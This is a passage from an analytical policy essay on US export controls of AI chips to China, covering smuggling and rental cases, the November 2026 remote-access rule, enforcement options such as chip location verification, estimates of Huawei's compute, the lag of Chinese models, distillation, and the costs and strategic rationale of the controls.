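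In late November reporters linked a Shanghai data center to the same executive and found Blackwell equipment there, according to Haslam (2026), in *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China*. The server maker Gigabyte replied that the rack found there was a licensed sample it had sent to Malaysia in late 2025. Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed how it got to Shanghai.

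For years Nvidia maintained that there was no such problem. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China. Hsu later admitted that his exports were going on that same month. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he did believe "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it".

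Senator Warren accused Huang of misleading the public. "It was not a lie," Huang answered, because he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. That answer covers only Megaspeed, while his 2025 statement was about chips in general. He also said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look in some of the boxes. In his written statement, Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. That could be true even if a great many chips reached China, since most of them pass through server makers and resellers first.

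### Whether rental was legal

Export law traditionally concerned things that cross borders, and a chip rented remotely stays where it is. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley, 2026) traces the legal position to January 2009, when BIS issued an opinion that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. The 2023 rule restricted Chinese companies' purchases abroad, but a Singaporean company could still buy H100s, install them in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese customer.

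The government now treats those arrangements more strictly. Morrison Foerster calls the November 2026 rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals "significant but contestable". It can also be hard to establish who owns the chips. Alibaba reportedly lent money to Megaspeed and took its Malaysian business as collateral, which makes it less clear whose chips Alibaba was renting.

Even the restriction on purchases became uncertain for a time. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that it applied to Chinese-owned companies everywhere. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an 18-month gap in enforcement might have let such companies buy Blackwell chips without a license. Trump administration officials disputed that there had been a gap.

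Patel and colleagues make a serious case for leaving rental alone. They argue that it sends profits to American companies, lets Washington monitor Chinese laboratories' work, and keeps those laboratories dependent on machines that Washington could cut off almost at once. Smuggled chips offer none of these advantages. But monitoring works only if someone checks what customers run, and data centers had little legal reason to do so until November 2026. Cutting off a customer is also too late if it has already trained and downloaded a model.

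### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The administration chose to restrict rental. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies when the seller has "knowledge" of that use, which in export law includes awareness that it is highly probable. If a data center takes on such customers later, its owner or operator must get a license then.

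The threshold is a combined TPP of more than 12,000,000. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold, as do about 334 B200s. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, so the threshold is low enough to catch any serious training project.

The rule counts "linked" data centers together to stop customers from splitting a large order among several buildings. Linked sites share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. A Chinese company could apparently still rent a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites. This would work poorly for training one large model, which needs fast links between its chips, but reasonably well for answering users' questions, which different sites can handle separately.

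The rule also has deliberate gaps. It exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use. The same chips can train language models, so enforcement depends on knowing what the customer does with them. BIS will review license applications case by case, without presuming denial. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

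The rule has a separate license requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American-owned buyers there are exempt only if the exporter reports the shipments, which Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says it must do monthly. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter export controls.

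Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face restrictions on future supplies. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that companies were already reacting before the deadline: Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, some data-center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had suspended loans for related projects.

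In its press release, BIS (2026) said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan's publication. The Treasury runs financial sanctions but doesn't normally write export controls. BIS must still process the license applications and enforce the rule, even though it has publicly distanced itself from the drafting.

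### Four ways to enforce the rules

One way to curb smuggling is to give BIS more officers, since it is small for this work. Its fiscal 2025 budget was about $191 million, less than a tenth of the value of the servers that reportedly went to OBON. Congress raised it to about $235 million the following year. In the early years of the controls, according to CNAS, one BIS officer abroad covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. More officers could visit data centers, compare serial numbers with sales records and investigate tips, without any change to the chips or burden on honest buyers. But they would not see what happens between visits, and they need the host government's cooperation. Still, doubling the 2025 budget would cost less than 5 percent of what Megaspeed reportedly spent on chips.

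**Customer checks.** Sellers can refuse a sale, whereas officers mostly investigate afterward. A seller that compared OBON's reported order with Thailand's data-center capacity would have had good reason to ask questions. A data center that rents out chips has to find out who owns its tenants and what they run. The remote-access rule already requires the ownership check. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on January 12, 2026, would go further by giving BIS authority over remote access itself. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that many people see a gap in the agency's current powers. The act could also cover chips in American data centers, which an export rule does not cover.

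Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects that cloud companies will have to verify customers more closely and record individual transactions. Many companies that have never dealt with a smuggler would have to pay for this. The greater weakness is that the rules rely on sellers to turn down business because of a suspicion. Nvidia, for example, made Megaspeed an official cloud partner despite Megaspeed's short history.

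**Location tracking.** The Chip Security Act is meant to detect chips that are moved after a legitimate sale, as the Shanghai rack apparently was. The version Cotton introduced in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that exported advanced chips have a way to verify their location. Sellers would have to report credible signs of diversion or tampering.

One way to locate a chip is to time its replies. A server in Singapore sends a challenge, and the chip answers with a signature that only it can produce. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the signal takes no more than 5 milliseconds to go there and back, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away and cannot be in China. A slow answer proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be congested. A chip that stops answering may have been smuggled or switched off, but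 investigators would at least know which chips to look for. Chips already in China might never answer.

Nvidia now has its own tracking software, **Fleet Intelligence**, which Huang told senators would help to detect and prevent smuggling. It avoids a government mandate, and Nvidia can use the information to decide whom to supply. But when Nvidia described software of this kind in December 2025, customers could choose whether to install it, and a smuggler would choose not to. Making the software a condition of sale would catch more smuggling, though Nvidia would still be checking on its own customers.

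Nvidia has argued strongly against mandatory controls inside chips. In August 2025 its security chief, David Reber, wrote that deliberate backdoors and kill switches would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. Supporters reply that a location check needs only a signed answer, and no power to read a customer's data or turn off a chip. That is a good reply to the fear of a kill switch, but the bill gave some reason for that fear because, as introduced, it also required the department to study further mechanisms, including ways to alter how illegally acquired chips work. Any checking system would also need secure keys and software, which can have flaws.

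The privacy objection is weaker if the system reports only a chip's country. Most large data centers are hard to hide, and the US government could limit who sees the records. Foreign customers may still dislike equipment that reports its location to Washington, and some might buy elsewhere. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, which Nvidia denied building. But the November rule has already reduced Nvidia's sales by requiring licenses for whole countries. A Malaysian buyer that could show where its chips were would have a stronger case for a license, so tracking might recover some of those sales.

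## Judging whether the controls work or backfire

Analysts can't observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, but they can measure how much computing power China makes, how far its models trail American ones and what the controls have cost. Model rankings get more attention than hardware figures but are much less informative about the controls' effect. The hardware figures come closest to isolating that effect, because analysts can trace particular shortages to particular rules.

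### How much computing power China makes

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has estimated how many AI chips Huawei and Nvidia will make in 2026 and how powerful those chips are, using Nvidia's H100 chip as the unit.

| 2026 estimate | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Average power per chip, in H100s | 0.59 | 3.9 |
| Total, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |

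Epoch AI puts Huawei's total at just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of its error range. McGuire had projected 4 percent for 2026 and 2 percent for 2027. Feith gave Congress a figure of 1 to 2 percent from the Institute for Progress, but it compares Huawei with all American production. Epoch AI counts theoretical arithmetic capacity, and Huawei's chips probably do worse in practice than this measure suggests because their software is less mature than Nvidia's.

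Memory is now the tightest limit on Huawei. Chinese companies bought roughly 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, before the American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM, while another 750,000 use slower memory and about 510,000 depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or obtained through smugglers. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

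Chipmaking tools are the next limit. Without EUV machines, SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter on its best mass-production process. TSMC fits about 224 million on the process Nvidia is using for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Huawei could compensate with bigger dies, but yield (the share of dies that work) falls steeply with size. In Epoch AI's example, a factory with a 70 percent yield on phone chips of 137 square millimeters would have a yield of only 12 percent at 800 square millimeters. Huawei's latest AI chip has two dies of about 400 square millimeters, down from two of about 665 in the previous one, and Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason.

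The rules on tools and memory were meant to cause these shortages. Companies rushed to stockpile 13 million stacks before the deadline, so they would presumably have kept buying without the rules. On hardware, then, there is good evidence that the controls have worked.

It is harder to estimate how many foreign chips China would have bought in a free market. Chinese companies have less money to spend than American ones, so some gap in computing power would exist even without controls. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud and internet companies plan to spend $650 billion this year. But the Institute for Progress quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said, "Money has never been the problem for us," and blamed the bans on advanced chips instead. Alibaba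 might also have planned to spend more if it could have bought Blackwell chips freely.

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia also overstates how far behind China is, because Chinese companies use many Nvidia chips. If Grunewald is right that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI compute, domestic production is a poor measure of the total.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the computing power of the chips in use at Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to find how much power the buildings could handle, then worked out which chips Huawei probably had available to fill them. Their estimate was the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central figure is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest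 AI data center in the world.

The 7 percent figure compares two sites, not two countries. Horinger had used only about 11 percent of the stock of Huawei's main 2025 chip, and two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger. The comparison matters most for training, which works best with many chips in one place.

The memory shortage will not last forever either. Epoch AI calculates that, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Huawei also plans to get around its lack of EUV by stacking layers of circuitry, and its first AI chip made this way is due in 2030. American rules do not explicitly cover many of the machines that bond the layers.

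### How far behind Chinese models are

A recent measurement found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail proprietary models by about three months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a proprietary model first reached the same score as each of the best open-weight models on a combined index of tests. On December 3 the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4 and has grown by one day every day since, so the result depends heavily on the measurement date.

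An average over many months is a steadier measure. Epoch AI finds that the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This only approximates the gap between China and the United States. The leading downloadable models are mostly Chinese, but a Chinese company could be keeping a better one to itself, and American companies have stronger models that they haven't released.

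The measured lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025, partly on tasks it had written itself. DeepSeek was furthest behind in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

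Chinese lab leaders say a shortage of chips holds them back. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had at most a 20 percent chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. He said serving customers used most of his team's computing power, which left little for research. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) describes similar caution elsewhere in the industry.

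But a lag of three or four months doesn't show how much the controls slowed Chinese labs. The controls may have done almost nothing, or the labs might have caught up without them. Amazon's Ergo, the best downloadable American model, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, nearly twice as far as Kimi, although no export control stops Amazon from buying chips. Skill, money and priorities clearly affect the lag as well.

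Chinese labs have also had better hardware than the rules intended. High-Flyer, the investment firm that founded DeepSeek, built two data centers before the controls began. Only four other Chinese companies had as many chips at the time, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Labs later added smuggled and rented chips to such stocks. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported in 2025 that DeepSeek still handled most user requests on Western hardware, and that using Huawei's chips had delayed the training of its next model.

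Chinese labs have also learned to do more with each chip. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, described such gains at DeepSeek and Moonshot in testimony to the House select committee on China. One widely used method divides a model into many specialized parts and runs only a few of them for each word. The scarcity of chips gave Chinese labs a strong reason to look for such methods. But they publish much of what they find, so American labs can apply the same methods to far more chips.

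Distillation may do the most to distort the lag between Chinese and American models as a measure of the controls. A developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic had said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese lab, MiniMax, held some 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with all three, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how many months of progress they were worth. Still, a lab that learns from a leading model's answers can stay fairly close to it with far fewer chips, so a short lag is weak evidence that the controls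 have failed.

The coming year may be more informative. *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* (The Information) reports that in November the US government and American labs both cracked down on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that the lag could grow to as much as nine months. If it does, Chinese labs must have depended on smuggling, rental and distillation, but it will be hard to tell how much each contributed, because the crackdowns happened at the same time.

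Even a perfect ranking of models would miss part of what the controls affect, because a country with more chips can serve more users and run more experiments with models of the same quality. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made this argument while predicting that China would probably match American models that year. The prediction overestimated China's progress, but the argument about total compute still holds.

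### What the controls cost

Huang and other critics say that the controls gave Huawei a protected market. James reported that domestic chips dominated China's AI market by August 2026. Epoch AI describes how the use of Huawei's chips could reinforce itself, because as more Chinese labs use them, they expose faults in Huawei's software, and Huawei improves it. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* raises the possibility that AI development, now centered on the United States, will shift toward China.

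There is some evidence that China's own chips are progressing. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026), DeepSeek said it was already serving substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950. A year earlier it had relied mainly on Western hardware. But running a model is easier than training one, and DeepSeek had struggled to train on Huawei's chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. That would be stronger evidence, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether the claim is plausible.

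Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing wanted self-reliance long before 2022. It set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and announced its "Made in China 2025" plan a year later. When Washington offered the H200, Beijing held up the deliveries. This evidence is convincing about the government's intentions, but less so about those of the Chinese companies that buy chips. Chinese labs had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software until the controls stopped them from buying all the Nvidia chips they wanted.

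But Huawei now lacks supply. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that in September 2026 the company shelved plans to sell AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home. More customers bring in money and expose software faults, but they don't provide EUV machines or HBM. Allen made much the same argument in 2022, and events have supported it so far, but it depends on the controls on tools and memory remaining effective.

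Critics also argue that lost sales mean less money for American research. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues (2024) studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under export controls. The suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 percent relative to the market around the announcements, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in all. Lending to these companies, their profits and their employment fell as well, and the researchers found no sign that they had replaced the lost customers with others at home or in friendly countries. However, the study covers many kinds of technology, and a fall in share prices doesn't show that companies cut research.

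In *Decoupling Risks* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, modeled a complete end to American chip sales in China. It estimated that companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year, and that their research spending would fall by 24 percent, or about $14 billion.

This forecast is for a much broader ban than the one in force, and it assumes that research spending shrinks along with sales. But Nvidia's spending on research and development rose from $7.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later, because other customers wanted more chips than it could make. The argument would be much stronger in a slump, when a lost Chinese order would leave a factory idle.

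Chinese retaliation has done more visible damage. On December 3, 2024, a day after the American rules on memory and tools, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and other electronics. In April 2025 it began to require licenses for exports of several rare earths, which go into motors, weapons and chipmaking tools. That October it announced its own version of the foreign direct product rule, covering foreign goods that contain small amounts of Chinese rare earths. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States had to resume sales of Nvidia's chips to restart Chinese shipments of key materials, which would mean that China's restrictions led the United States to loosen its chip controls.

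Supporters can point out that China could have restricted rare earths even without the chip controls. It held them back from Japan in 2010 during a dispute over a fishing boat, and the April 2025 licenses were a response to tariffs. But every new chip control gives Beijing another occasion to restrict them, at least until other countries build enough refineries. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that in July 2026 China's embassy condemned the three chip bills before Congress and warned against "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. The embassy did not threaten any particular response.

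Pressure on allies could backfire more slowly. CNAS (2025) warned that traditional partners' growing concern about relying on American technology could lead them to look for chips elsewhere. They have few alternatives for now, as Huawei's canceled foreign sales show. The more immediate danger is political, since Washington needs the Dutch and Japanese governments to keep restricting their own toolmakers.

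### Whether a lead makes anyone safer

Supporters who want to keep China behind still have to explain why the lead matters. Anthropic argues that democracies have to lead so that authoritarian governments don't write the rules for AI or use the best models to automate repression. Amodei made a separate argument about safety in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), writing that export controls could create a "security buffer" that would give researchers more time to learn how models work before the most powerful ones arrive.

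A lead gives a country time for safety work only if it is long enough. A country two years ahead could spend a year on safety and stay in front, but one that is three months ahead would lose its lead in a three-month pause. The country also has to be willing to slow down, and export controls don't require American companies to do that.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman take the opposite view in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that the belief driving a race to superintelligence, that the winner gains a decisive military advantage, also makes the race so dangerous. It gives a country that expects to lose a reason to attack first, and it gives both sides a reason to skimp on safety. They criticize the race rather than chip controls, but their argument applies to any control meant to produce the largest possible lead.

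Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, puts recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build better AI) at the center of the current debate over the controls. If AI does speed up its own development, a small lead in compute could become a large lead in ability. Amodei's buffer would then be more valuable, and a rival would have more to gain by preventing it.

Some critics worry most about a war over Taiwan. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, argued in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025) that the controls reduce what China would lose in such a war. If Chinese companies can't use TSMC's best factories, China loses less when those factories are destroyed, while the United States loses most of its supply. Thompson would let China buy advanced chips again and tighten the controls on chipmaking tools, which is close to the order Khan proposed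 in 2021. China would lose far more in a war than its access to chips, and its claim to the island is much older than TSMC, so the controls are unlikely to determine whether it attacks. But they do remove one of its reasons not to, and that reason matters more as AI becomes more important.
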